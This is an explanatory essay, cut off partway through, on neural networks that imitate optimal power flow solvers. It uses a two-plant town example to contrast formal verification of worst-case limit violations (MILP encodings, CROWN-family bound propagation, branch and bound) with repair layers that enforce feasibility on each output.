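# What learned power-grid optimization shows about verifying machine learning

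## The dispatch problem, the network that imitates the solver, and what counts as a guarantee

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet the demand on an electricity grid while respecting the limits on its plants, lines and voltages. Carpentier posed it in 1962, and grid operators now solve some version of it day and night. In recent years researchers have trained neural networks to imitate OPF solvers. Such a network, or proxy, takes the demand as input and returns a dispatch, the list of what each plant should produce, without doing any optimization. It can be thousands of times faster than some conventional solvers, but it can also return a dispatch that overloads a line.

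That defect is of interest well beyond grid engineering. The limits on a dispatch are already written as equations and inequalities, whereas in most uses of machine learning nobody can write a formula for which outputs are acceptable. This makes the grid a good place to seek a proof that a trained network's outputs stay within the limits for every input it may receive, which is a stronger guarantee than good test scores.

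### A town with two plants

A grid model consists of buses and lines. A bus is a connection point, where generators feed power in and consumers (the load, or demand) draw it out. A line carries power between two buses, up to a safe maximum. Grids store very little energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. In the models, one plant, the slack generator, has no output target and produces whatever power is still needed after the others have produced theirs.

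In a simple example, a town's load d lies between 60 and 100 MW. Plant A is cheap but some distance away, and the line from it to the town can carry at most 70 MW. Plant B is in the town but expensive. Up to 70 MW, the cheapest dispatch is to run A alone. Above that, the line is full and B has to cover the remainder, so the optimum is B = max(0, d − 70), with A supplying d − B. Engineers call this congestion. *Optimization in Modern Power Systems* (Chatzivasileiadis, 2018) explains that a full line forces the operator to use more expensive units downstream, which raises the total cost.

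Real grids have hundreds or thousands of buses, and their lines form loops. The operator cannot choose the route power takes through a loop, because it divides among the parallel paths according to physical laws. In a three-bus example from Chatzivasileiadis, a third of every extra megawatt sent from bus 2 to bus 1 flows through bus 3 instead of along the direct line. A plant can therefore overload a line it is not directly connected to.

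The standard simplified statement of the problem, DC-OPF, handles this with one auxiliary number per bus, the voltage angle θ, which gives the bus's position in the alternating-current cycle relative to a reference bus. Power flows from the larger angle to the smaller, in proportion to the difference. Write gᵢ for the output of generator i, cᵢ for its cost per megawatt-hour, dₙ for the load at bus n, and xₙₘ for the reactance of the line between buses n and m (its opposition to alternating current). DC-OPF chooses the outputs and the angles so as to minimise the total cost, Σ cᵢgᵢ, subject to these constraints:

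- Power balance at every bus n: (generation at n) − dₙ = Σₘ (θₙ − θₘ)/xₙₘ
- Line limits, for every line: −Fₙₘ ≤ (θₙ − θₘ)/xₙₘ ≤ Fₙₘ
- Generator limits, for every plant: Lᵢ ≤ gᵢ ≤ Uᵢ

The left side of the balance equation is the surplus at a bus, and the right side is the sum of the flows leaving it. F is the capacity of a line, and L and U are the lowest and highest output of a plant. For the town, the constraints reduce to A + B = d and A ≤ 70, with neither plant below zero and both large enough that their upper limits never matter. Every expression is linear, so a linear-programming solver can find a dispatch and prove that no cheaper one exists.

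DC-OPF is a linearization of the true equations. Its name dates from the 1960s, though the method does not involve direct current. It assumes that the resistance of a line is negligible compared with its reactance, that every voltage is at its nominal value, and that angle differences are small enough to treat the sine of an angle as equal to the angle. At 30 degrees, the sine is 0.5 and the angle is 0.524 radians, an error of about 5%.

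AC-OPF drops these assumptions. It includes reactive power (power that swings back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing net work), treats the voltage at each bus as a variable with its own limits, and accounts for the energy that lines lose as heat. Power then depends on products of voltages, which makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a dispatch that is cheaper than any similar one but not the cheapest overall. *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, a series from the US energy regulator FERC, says that AC-OPF also takes longer to solve and needs better data. It estimates that a good solution technique could save tens of billions of dollars a year.

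### How much the speed is worth

A dispatch goes out of date when demand changes, the wind drops or a plant trips. *History of Optimal Power Flow and Formulations* (Cain, O'Neill and Castillo, 2012) lists yearly runs for planning, daily runs for the day-ahead market, hourly runs, and runs as often as every five minutes. PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, sends generators a new output signal every five minutes. In Texas, the latest run behind the prices in ERCOT's *Real-Time Market* is normally at most five minutes old.

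Five minutes is ample time to solve a single routine dispatch, though, so it hardly needs a proxy. *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch* (2023) reports that US real-time markets solve dispatch as linear programs with tens of thousands of variables and constraints, and that good solvers typically finish one in a few seconds. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) notes that even AC-OPF on more than 50,000 buses takes only minutes with off-the-shelf software.

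The better argument is the number of scenarios operators have to analyse. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, observe that as generation and demand become more uncertain, operators must analyse many scenarios close to real time. At three seconds each, ten thousand scenarios take more than eight hours on one machine, which is too late for the results to be useful.

Published speedups should also be read with care. *DeepOPF* (Pan, Zhao and Chen, 2019), one of the early proxies for DC-OPF, reports a 135-fold speedup on a 300-bus test grid, taking 0.37 milliseconds where PYPOWER, an open-source Python package, takes 50. A sequel compares with the commercial solver Gurobi on a stricter version of the problem, which also guards against equipment failures. There *DeepOPF* (2019) is up to two orders of magnitude faster in typical conditions but only up to one when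 the grid is congested, which is when the limits bind.

### The network that imitates the solver

Venzke and colleagues use the usual method. They fix a grid, let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, draw 100,000 combinations of loads, and use a conventional solver to find the optimal dispatch for each one. They train the network on four fifths of these pairs and test it on the rest. The network takes the load at every bus, passes it through three layers of 50 neurons, and returns the output of every generator except the slack, whose output is the total load minus the output of the other generators. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between predicted and optimal outputs. Because the grid's layout is fixed throughout, the network still imitates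 the solver for the original grid after a line goes out of service.

A proxy for the town needs only one neuron. Suppose training produces B = max(0, 0.95(d − 71)), with A as the slack generator supplying the rest. Plant B then starts 1 MW too late and its output rises 5% too slowly, which are modest errors for a fitted curve. At d = 100, the proxy sets B to 27.55 MW instead of the optimal 30 MW, and A sends 72.45 MW down a line with a limit of 70 MW. That 2.45 MW overload is the largest for any load between 60 and 100 MW, and the average overload is 1.26 MW if all loads in that range are equally likely.

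The faulty dispatch is also cheaper than the correct one, because it replaces expensive local power with cheap power that the line has no room to carry. The same happens on larger grids. In Venzke and colleagues' tests, the average cost gap was slightly negative on three of the seven grids. A small or negative cost gap is therefore not evidence that a dispatch is sound.

The overload in the example falls on the slack generator's line because the network's errors in the other outputs add up at the slack. Venzke and colleagues trained 35 networks, five for each of seven test grids, and searched each for its worst case. The largest generator violation was at the slack generator in 18 of the networks, and the largest line overload was on a line next to the slack bus in 24.

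Some limits can be built into the network's design. Pan and colleagues have the network predict a fraction between 0 and 1 for each plant and scale it to the plant's range, so that no plant but the slack can leave its range. Line flows depend on all the outputs together, and the training loss includes a penalty for them. To compute the penalty for a line, they square its relative loading and subtract one. The result is negative for any line below its limit, so spare room on many lines can offset an overload on one. The penalty also has a weight of only 0.00001, against 1 for the prediction error. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, penalise only the square of the excess over a limit, so spare room can't offset an overload. But both penalties are averaged over sampled loads, and can be low even if the network violates limits badly for a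 few loads.

For AC-OPF, a designer also has to decide how much of the grid's state the network should predict. Giraud and colleagues compare two designs. Their power network predicts each generator's real power and voltage setting, and a conventional power-flow calculation then works out the rest, so supply meets demand exactly. This method is 40 to 140 times faster than solving AC-OPF with PyPower. Their voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give the currents and flows. It is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than PyPower, but the predicted voltages correspond to slightly different loads from those consumers actually draw.

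### Four claims that go by the name "feasible"

A dispatch is feasible if it satisfies every limit. A proxy, however, is a rule that produces a dispatch for each input, and people have called proxies feasible on very different grounds. V(d) denotes the violation at load d, which is zero where the limits hold, and D denotes the input domain, the set of loads that a claim of feasibility covers.

| Claim | In symbols | What it ranges over | The town's proxy |
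|---|---|---|---|
| Low average violation | mean of V(d) is small | a distribution of loads | 1.26 MW for uniform load |
| Clean test set | V(d₁) = … = V(dₖ) = 0 | the k sampled loads | holds for any sample with no load above 70 MW |
| Certified bound above zero | V(d) ≤ c for all d in D | every load in the domain | c = 30 MW is easy to prove; the smallest valid c is 2.45 MW |
| Proof of zero violation | V(d) = 0 for all d in D | every load in the domain | false on 60–100 MW, true on 60–70 MW |

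A proxy's average overload depends on the distribution of loads as well as on the proxy. In a cold week with the town's load spread evenly over 90 to 100 MW, the same proxy overloads the line by 2.2 MW on average instead of 1.26. Totals across the grid can also hide errors. On a 793-bus grid, the voltage network that Giraud and colleagues trained with worst-case penalties matches total real demand to 98.7%, but the match at individual loads averages only 84.9%, because surpluses at some buses cancel shortfalls at others in the total.

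Passing every test case does not prove that a network will always produce feasible solutions, though authors have sometimes written as if it did. Pan and colleagues state that their proxy "always generates feasible solutions". Their procedure includes a repair step for bad outputs, but the evidence for the network itself is 10,000 test cases on each of four grids, with every load within 10% of its default. Venzke and colleagues cite later work by Chen and Zhang showing that the approach can fail to give feasible solutions.

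Random testing can miss such a failure. If one load pattern in 10,000 breaks a limit, a test of 5,000 random patterns finds no violations about 61% of the time. When 5,000 independent draws produce no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.06% of patterns from the same distribution break a limit, but we can't conclude how severe those violations would be. In the town example, three quarters of the loads overload the line, so ten random draws would almost certainly expose the fault. But when a hundred loads vary at once, the dangerous combinations may be so rare that random sampling practically never includes one.

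A high feasibility rate, meaning a high share of test cases without a violation, is a weaker result than a test set with no violations at all. The AC version of the early proxy, *DeepOPF* (2020), has a rate above 99% before its repair step. A grid dispatched every five minutes has 288 dispatches a day, so a failure rate of 1% would mean nearly three dispatches with violations daily.

A certified bound covers every load in the domain, including those that nobody sampled. Researchers obtain one with a verifier, a program that analyzes the network's formula over the whole domain at once. On a 57-bus grid with a nominal load of 1,250 MW, Giraud and colleagues' power network, trained with worst-case penalties, broke no limit on generators' real power in 5,000 test cases. The certified bound on its violations of those limits was 1.31 per unit, or 131 MW on the usual base of 100 MVA. Both results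 can be true because the worst violation over the whole domain is at least as large as the largest found in testing and at most as large as the certified bound.

The true value could be anywhere between 0 and 131 MW. The verifier had a time limit of 100 seconds on that grid, and more computation might have lowered the upper bound. The town example shows how uninformative a correct bound can be. Plant A never supplies more than the entire load, so the overload can never exceed 100 − 70 = 30 MW. This bound is valid, but it is about twelve times the exact figure of 2.45 MW. An operator with 3 MW of spare margin on the line could accept the proxy based on the exact figure, but would have to reject it if the 30 MW bound were all they knew.

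Some proxies have an architecture that guarantees a feasible dispatch, and *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites a line of research on them. For other networks the proof has to come after training. It may succeed for one family of limits and fail for another, so a proof for one family is not enough to show that a dispatch is safe. Venzke and colleagues proved that no load in the domain could make their proxies for a 57-bus grid overload a line, but the same proxies had a worst-case violation of the generator limits of 23.7 MW. Giraud and colleagues report a bound of zero, to the two decimals they print, on violations of the line-flow limits on the 57-bus grid and of the generator voltage limits on a 118-bus grid. The 118-bus network still had a bound of 1.14 per unit on violations of the generators' real-power limits. A proof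 also holds only within its domain. The town's proxy is provably harmless up to 70 MW but overloads the line at every load above that.

All four claims also depend on the model of the grid, because computing V(d) with a different set of equations can reverse the result. Baker shows, under light assumptions, that no solution of DC-OPF satisfies the AC equations. The main reason is that total generation equals total load in DC-OPF, while in the AC model it must exceed the load as soon as any line carries power, because lines lose energy. Even if the slack generator covers the losses, the DC solution's voltages and angles still fail the AC equations.

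Suppose 72 MW must leave plant A for 70 MW to reach the town. Then even the optimal DC dispatch overloads the sending end of the line by 2 MW whenever the load is above 70 MW, so proving that a proxy matches that dispatch perfectly would not prove that the line stays within its limit. Operators know this, and many adjust DC results until they satisfy the AC equations. The AC model is closer to the physical grid, but it too is accurate only if its parameters are.

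### What a result on the grid would be evidence of

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* reports that although some proxies are feasible by construction, the lack of worst-case performance guarantees (on the cost of a dispatch, for instance) still hinders the wide use of proxies. That is reason enough for the power industry to work on such guarantees. Venzke and colleagues had a larger aim from the start, presenting OPF as a "guiding example" for guarantees about neural networks in general. This raises the question of what success or failure with OPF would show about learned components elsewhere.

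Power grids offer unusually good conditions for verifying a neural network. The grid's limits are written as formulas, the inputs have known ranges, the networks have a few hundred neurons, and a trusted solver can supply the right answer for comparison. Few other learned components have all of these advantages, so a failure here would be easier to interpret than a success. If nobody can prove useful bounds on a proxy this small, with equations this familiar, the prospects for proofs about larger systems in less understood settings look poor, unless the obstacle is peculiar to power flow. A success would show that proof is possible where the limits have already been written down. How far it applied to other systems would depend on how much of it was due to the verification method and how much to the equations.

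## The first view: prove limits on the trained network

Some researchers think that before anyone connects a proxy to a grid, a verifier should prove a bound on the worst violation the trained network can cause, and the operator should use that bound to decide whether to connect it. In power engineering, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis's group at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), which includes Venzke and Giraud, takes this approach, as does Chevalier, who has published with Chatzivasileiadis. Many of the algorithms come from the developers of α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose neural network verifier that has won the field's international competition several times.

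Supporters of this view argue first that finding no violations in a test set does not prove there are none elsewhere, the reason Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) give in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* for turning to formal methods. Loads vary continuously, so no test set can cover the domain, and a larger one helps little when there are many loads. The 118-bus test grid has 99 loads, and testing only the lowest and highest value of each, in every combination, would take 2⁹⁹ runs, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Venzke and colleagues also found that the loads causing the worst violations were on the boundary of the domain.

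A directed search finds bad inputs more effectively than random draws, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives an example from image classification. Researchers published defences against adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies) after testing them on the attacks known at the time, but new attacks later defeated several of these defences.

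A proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula whose weights no longer change. In the proxies described so far, every operation either computes a weighted sum or replaces a negative number with zero. A verifier can analyze those operations for all loads at once.

### The worst case as an optimization problem

OPF takes a load and looks for the cheapest dispatch. Venzke and colleagues instead take the network and look for the load with the largest violation:

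maximise V(d) over all d in D, where the dispatch is the network's output for d

The load is now the unknown. The constraints are the limits of the domain, the network's own equations, and the equations that compute violations from a dispatch. A generator's violation is the amount by which its output exceeds its maximum or falls below its minimum. To compute line flows, Venzke and colleagues multiply the surplus at each bus by a fixed matrix, whose entries give the share of each injected megawatt that flows over each line. In the DC model, line flows are therefore linear in the loads and the dispatch.

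If the maximum is zero, no load in the domain breaks a limit. If it is above zero, the solution includes the load that causes the violation, and an engineer can confirm it by running the network on that load.

For the town, the task is to maximise d − B − 70 for loads between 60 and 100 MW, where B = max(0, 0.95(d − 71)). A sketch on paper is enough to solve this, but a problem with 99 loads and 150 neurons needs a solver. The difficulty comes from the "max", which puts a kink in the formula at every neuron.

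### One binary variable for each neuron

This kinked function is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron that computes the weighted sum z outputs y = max(0, z). The neuron is either inactive, with y = 0, or active, with y = z. A linear program can't express this choice, but a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can, because it can restrict some variables to 0 or 1.

Suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues describe the neuron with a binary variable s and four constraints:

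- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and the third has no effect because y can't exceed u anyway. If s = 0, the first and third force y to be zero, and the fourth has no effect because z is never below l. The constraints also rule out s = 1 when z is negative and s = 0 when z is positive, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. This is called a "big-M" encoding, after the large constants (here l and u) that switch off a constraint when it should not apply.

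In the town, z = 0.95(d − 71) ranges from −10.45 to 27.55. With s = 0, the load is at most 71 MW and B is zero, so the overload peaks at 1.0 MW. With s = 1, the load is at least 71 MW and the overload is 0.05d − 2.55, which peaks at 2.45 MW when d = 100. The worst-case violation is therefore 2.45 MW.

The proxies that Venzke and colleagues trained have 150 neurons, so the binary variables have 2¹⁵⁰ possible settings. A solver can rule out most of them without checking each one, but fewer variables still make the problem easier. Tjeng and colleagues remove the variable for any neuron that cannot change state within the domain. If u is at most zero, the neuron is always inactive, and if l is at least zero, it is always active. Tight values of l and u therefore eliminate variables and strengthen the constraints that remain. Since the tightest bounds are slow to compute, Tjeng and colleagues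 start with quicker ones and refine them only for neurons whose state is still undetermined. Venzke and colleagues also shrink the program by setting 80% of the network's weights to zero during training.

The same encoding can bound how far a proxy's dispatch is from the optimal one, or how much more it costs. The optimal dispatch depends on the load, which the verifier is still searching for, so it can't be computed in advance. Venzke and colleagues therefore add the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a DC dispatch satisfies exactly when it is optimal. One condition is that each limit either binds or has a price of zero, which takes another binary variable per limit to encode. In the town, the largest gap between the proxy's output for B and the optimal output is again 2.45 MW, because every megawatt that B doesn't produce has to come over the line.

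### Bounds without a search

Bound propagation is faster because it doesn't compute the exact worst case. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, passes a lowest and a highest value through the network one operation at a time. In the town, the load is between 60 and 100 MW, so B is between 0 and 27.55 MW. The flow on the line is d − B, which can't exceed 100 − 0 = 100 MW, and this certifies an overload of at most 30 MW.

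That bound is valid, but it combines a load of 100 MW with B = 0, and B is zero only for loads up to 71 MW. Intervals give the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on each other. In a network with several layers, loose bounds on one layer make the bounds on the next even looser.

Linear bounds preserve some of that relation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. The upper line, y = u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can be y = αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, because max(0, z) never falls below such a line.

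For the town, this gives B ≥ 0.95α(d − 71), so the overload is at most d − 0.95α(d − 71) − 70. For a given slope α, this bound depends only on the load d and is largest at d = 100, where it equals 30 − 27.55α. A slope of 0 gives the same 30 MW bound as interval arithmetic, and a slope of 0.5 gives 16.2 MW. A slope of 1 gives B ≥ 0.95(d − 71), which certifies a bound of 2.45 MW, the exact answer.

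All of these bounds are valid, and the slope determines only how useful they are. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, used the same slope for both lines. In the town that slope is 27.55/38 = 0.725, which would certify 10.0 MW. CROWN allows the slopes to differ, and Zhang and colleagues report that this improved certified bounds by up to 26%.

CROWN sets its slopes by a fixed rule. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, adjusts them step by step to tighten the final bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. In the town, the ceiling of 30 − 27.55α falls as the slope α rises, so the adjustment ends at α = 1. The adjustment can stop at any point, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

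For a network with several layers, CROWN works backwards from the violation. It writes the violation as a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs, then replaces each output with one of its two lines. To get an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. (The town example used the lower line for B because B counts negatively in the overload.) The result is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the step until only the loads remain. If each load has its own range, the final function is largest when loads with positive coefficients are at the top of their ranges and loads with negative coefficients are at the bottom.

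This is harder in general than the town example suggests. Tjeng and colleagues note that if s may take any value between 0 and 1, their four constraints become a known linear relaxation of the ReLU. On a graph of y against z, the relaxation is a triangle bounded by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and CROWN's upper line. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of the mathematics, if a neuron has only one input, every corner of the relaxed region is a state the neuron can actually take. A linear quantity such as the town's overload reaches its maximum at a corner, so the relaxation gives the exact maximum. The corners aren't guaranteed to be real states when a neuron has many inputs, and according to the survey, big-M relaxations can often be quite poor.

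### Splitting the domain

Linear bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. Suppose the operator also wants proof that the proxy never runs the expensive plant more than necessary, meaning B never exceeds max(0, d − 70). This is true, but the proof needs an upper bound on B, and the upper line runs from B = 0 at 60 MW to B = 27.55 at 100 MW. At a load of 70 MW, the town needs nothing from plant B, but the line allows 6.9 MW, so linear bounds certify only that the excess is at most 6.9 MW.

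Splitting the domain at d = 71, where the neuron changes state, solves this. Below 71 MW, B is zero and can't be excessive. Above it, B is 0.95(d − 71), which is always at least 1 MW less than necessary. Neither half has a kink, so the bounds on each are exact, and together they prove that the excess is zero. For the overload, the same split gives 1.0 MW on the lower half and 2.45 MW on the upper half. This doesn't improve the overload bound, because the linear bound was already exact.

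This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole domain. If that bound is too loose, it picks a neuron that can be in either state, splits the problem into the loads that make it active and the loads that make it inactive, and bounds each part. It discards every part it can prove safe and splits the others again. MILP solvers do much the same with the binary variables.

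Splitting is harder to combine with CROWN than the town example suggests. With one load, a split just shortens the interval, but with many loads it cuts the box of possible loads at a slant. CROWN can't use that cut because it takes its maximum over the whole box. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a multiplier β for each split.

For example, on the town's inactive side, B is zero and the overload is d − 70, so the maximum over the full range of 60 to 100 MW is 30 MW. Since z is never positive on this side, adding −βz to the overload can't make it smaller for any β ≥ 0, so the maximum of d − 70 − βz over the full range is still a valid ceiling. With β = 1/0.95, the expression becomes d − 70 − (d − 71), which equals 1 for every load, and the ceiling drops from 30 MW to 1.0 MW without any change to the interval. As with α, the program can tune β gradually, because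 every β ≥ 0 gives a true bound.

AC-OPF is harder to verify because its products and squares of voltages turn the MILP into a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) cite an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid in which the solver had not determined the worst line overload after five hours. They therefore relax both the binary variables and the quadratic equations.

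*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends splitting to functions such as squares and sines with a method called GenBaB. A ReLU has an obvious split point at zero, but these functions don't. GenBaB therefore computes good split points in advance, choosing those that leave the least area between the upper and lower bounding lines, and stores them in a table.

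Splitting the range of x tightens the linear bounds on x². When x is between 0 and 2, the tightest parallel lines are 2x above and 2x − 1 below, which are 1 apart. After a split at x = 1, the lines in each half are only 0.25 apart. Further splits shrink the gap but never close it, whereas a single split at zero makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on a standard AC-OPF benchmark of 23 questions about whether a network's dispatch can violate constraints such as generation limits and power balance. An attack found a violation in one case, and GenBaB proved that none was possible in the other 22. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16. When it split only the ReLUs, it proved 18 or 21, depending on how it chose the next neuron. With the better method of choosing, splitting the ReLUs thus added five proofs, and also splitting the physical equations added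 one more.

### Sound, complete and stopped early

A verifier is sound if everything it declares proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. When used to check whether the town's overload stays within 3 MW, it computes an upper bound of 30 MW and has to return "unknown", although the answer is yes. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which applies verification to keeping a grid stable after a fault, describes the same asymmetry, in which a bound on the safe side of the limit proves the system is safe, but a bound on the unsafe side doesn't show whether it is safe or unsafe.

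Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many neurons, so at worst the verifier splits all those that can change state, and each remaining part is linear. Plain CROWN with splitting doesn't have this guarantee, because it can't detect when no load satisfies a combination of splits. The proof doesn't apply to AC equations, because splitting never completely closes the gap around a square. If the true worst case there is exactly at the limit, the verifier may keep splitting forever.

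A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer every question only if it has unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that with a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one, except that more time lets it answer more questions. A MILP solver that stops early still provides a proven ceiling on the violation, and usually also the worst load it has found so far. If it stopped with a ceiling of 10 MW after trying a load of 71 MW in the town, the operator would know that the worst overload was between 1.0 and 10 MW. Venzke and colleagues ran their searches for the worst violations until the ceiling matched the worst violation found.

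A shortcut in their method raises a question of soundness, though. To reduce the number of binary variables, they fixed every neuron that had the same state on all training and test samples. On average, they fixed 17.1% of neurons as always active and 39.4% as always inactive. Tjeng and colleagues, by contrast, fix a neuron only when its bounds prove that its state can't change.

The difference matters if an unsampled load would change the state of a fixed neuron. If no sampled load in the town had exceeded 71 MW, fixing s at 0 in the four constraints would exclude all loads above 71 MW from the search, and the solver would report a worst case of 1.0 MW instead of 2.45 MW. With 100,000 samples, such a mistake is unlikely for one load but harder to rule out for 99, especially since the worst cases lie at the edges of the domain. The published figures are therefore exact for the program that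 Venzke and colleagues solved, but they are exact for the trained network only if no fixed neuron changes state anywhere in the domain.

Software can also be unsound when the theory behind it is correct. Shi and colleagues compared several verifiers on 100 test images for one network. An attack showed that at most 92 of the cases could be proved, but the published result for a competing verifier was 96.

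### From a yes or no to a number of megawatts

A MILP solver returns the size of the worst violation directly. α,β-CROWN instead checks whether a stated limit holds, so it can confirm that an overload never exceeds 5 MW but can't say by itself what the maximum is. Giraud and colleagues obtain a figure by binary search. They start from a range that contains the worst violation, ask about its midpoint, and use the answer to narrow the range. For the town, starting from the 30 MW of interval arithmetic, the search could go as follows:

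| Is the overload always at most … | Verifier's answer | Worst overload now lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 15 MW? | proven | 0 and 15 MW |
| 7.5 MW? | proven | 0 and 7.5 MW |
| 3.75 MW? | proven | 0 and 3.75 MW |
| 1.875 MW? | counterexample: 2.25 MW at d = 96 | 2.25 and 3.75 MW |
| 3 MW? | proven | 2.25 and 3 MW |
| 2.625 MW? | proven | 2.25 and 2.625 MW |
| 2.4375 MW? | counterexample: 2.45 MW at d = 100 | 2.45 and 2.625 MW |

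The search ends when the range is narrow enough or the total time runs out. The upper end of the range is then the certified bound, which would be 2.625 MW after these seven questions.

On a real grid, the verifier runs out of time on some questions. When it does, Giraud and colleagues raise the lower end of the range to the value they asked about, as if the verifier had found a counterexample. This lets the search continue, but from then on the lower end is no longer proven. If the question about 3.75 MW timed out in the town, the search would continue between 3.75 and 7.5 MW and could never report less than 3.75 MW, although the true worst case is 2.45 MW. The result would still be sound, because the upper end changes only after a proof. A large certified bound can thus be due to a dangerous network, a loose relaxation or a short time limit, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

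### What the proof is tied to

These methods need a formula for every step from the load to the quantity being limited. Giraud and colleagues could therefore bound only the generators' real power and voltage settings for their power network. Its line flows come from an iterative power-flow calculation, which has no fixed sequence of operations through which to propagate bounds. The problem is worse when the limit concerns how a grid behaves over time. *Closing the Loop* (2022), a study of trustworthy machine learning in power systems, presents a network trained to predict how well oscillations die down in a planned North Sea wind hub. It describes the true relation between dispatch and damping as too intractable for a global worst-case guarantee.

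Even where the formula exists, a proof covers only one set of weights. If engineers retrain the proxy on a new season's data, they need a new proof. Training a proxy to have a small certified bound makes a good result more likely but doesn't replace the final check.

The proof also covers only the loads in its domain, so the town's 2.45 MW bound is proven only for loads up to 100 MW. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because DC-OPF often had no solution beyond it. An operator can at least check whether the current load is inside the domain, and use a conventional solver if it isn't.

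The shape of the domain matters as well as its size. If each load varies independently, the domain includes combinations that may never occur, such as one district at its peak while its neighbour is at its minimum. The worst case may be one of these. The method of Venzke and colleagues allows any linear restriction on the loads, so engineers could exclude such combinations. The guarantee would then depend on those combinations not occurring.

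Finally, the proof assumes one grid topology, meaning one arrangement of lines in service. In the DC model, a bound on the generators still holds after a line is lost, as long as the grid stays connected, because the trained network returns the same dispatch as before. But power takes new paths, so a bound on line flows no longer holds. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so it can lose one line in 186 ways and two lines in 17,205 ways. The encoding of the trained network would be the same in each case, but the matrix that gives the flows would change, and the verifier would have to bound the overloads again. An operator who has verified only the intact grid has no guarantee for line flows in the minutes after a line trips.

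## The second view: correct or check each output

After a line trips, the proven bound on line flows no longer holds, but the operator can still check the next dispatch before sending it out. To do this, the operator multiplies the surplus at each bus by the new flow matrix and compares every flow with its limit. In the town, that takes one subtraction, d − B, and one comparison with 70 MW.

Some researchers therefore make the surrounding system safe instead of verifying the network. A check only has to handle the load that occurred, not every load that might occur. An iterative power-flow calculation stopped Giraud and colleagues from bounding AC line flows, but a check only needs to run that calculation once. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the network's size or weights, so engineers can retrain the network without a new proof. A badly trained network makes the system slower or more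 expensive, but the system still enforces the same constraints.

Pascal Van Hentenryck's group at Georgia Tech has developed this approach furthest in power engineering. The group's *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* argues that screening proxies by their worst case takes a lot of computation and leads to "overly pessimistic" conclusions. Such screening would reject a proxy that fails on one load pattern in a million, even though a check could catch that pattern whenever it came up. The strength of this argument depends on which limits the surrounding system enforces.

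### Layers that enforce limits

*End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) adds a repair step to the end of the network. Economic dispatch is the form of DC-OPF that US electricity markets use. The network first predicts an output for each plant between zero and the plant's maximum. These outputs rarely add up to the demand, so a "power balance layer" moves every plant the same fraction of the way towards its maximum if the total is too low, or towards zero if it is too high.

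Suppose two plants can produce at most 70 and 50 MW, the network predicts 40 and 30 MW, and demand is 85 MW. The prediction is 15 MW short. The plants have 30 and 20 MW of headroom, so the shortfall is 30% of the 50 MW total. The layer therefore raises each plant's output by 30% of its own headroom, to 49 and 36 MW, which add up to 85. If demand were 56 MW, the prediction would be 14 MW too high, and the layer would cut each plant's output by 20%, to 32 and 24 MW.

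The proof that this always works is short. Write pᵢ for the predicted output of plant i, Pᵢ for its maximum and D for total demand. When the prediction falls short, the layer computes

η = (D − Σpᵢ) / (ΣPᵢ − Σpᵢ)

and replaces each pᵢ with pᵢ + η(Pᵢ − pᵢ). If the plants can together meet the demand, η is between 0 and 1, so no plant exceeds its maximum. The total rises by η times the combined headroom, which is exactly the shortfall. Nothing in this argument refers to the network's weights, so it holds for every load and every prediction within the plants' ranges.

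A second layer secures reserves, the spare capacity that plants hold back in case another plant fails. Suppose two 100 MW plants can each count at most 50 MW as reserve, demand is 110 MW, and the reserve requirement is 80 MW. At predicted outputs of 15 and 95 MW, the plants hold 50 and 5 MW in reserve, which is 25 MW too little. The first plant can produce more without losing any countable reserve, so the layer shifts 25 MW of output to it from the second. The outputs become 40 and 70 MW, and the reserves 50 and 30 MW. Chen and colleagues prove that this layer finds a dispatch that meets the requirement whenever one exists.

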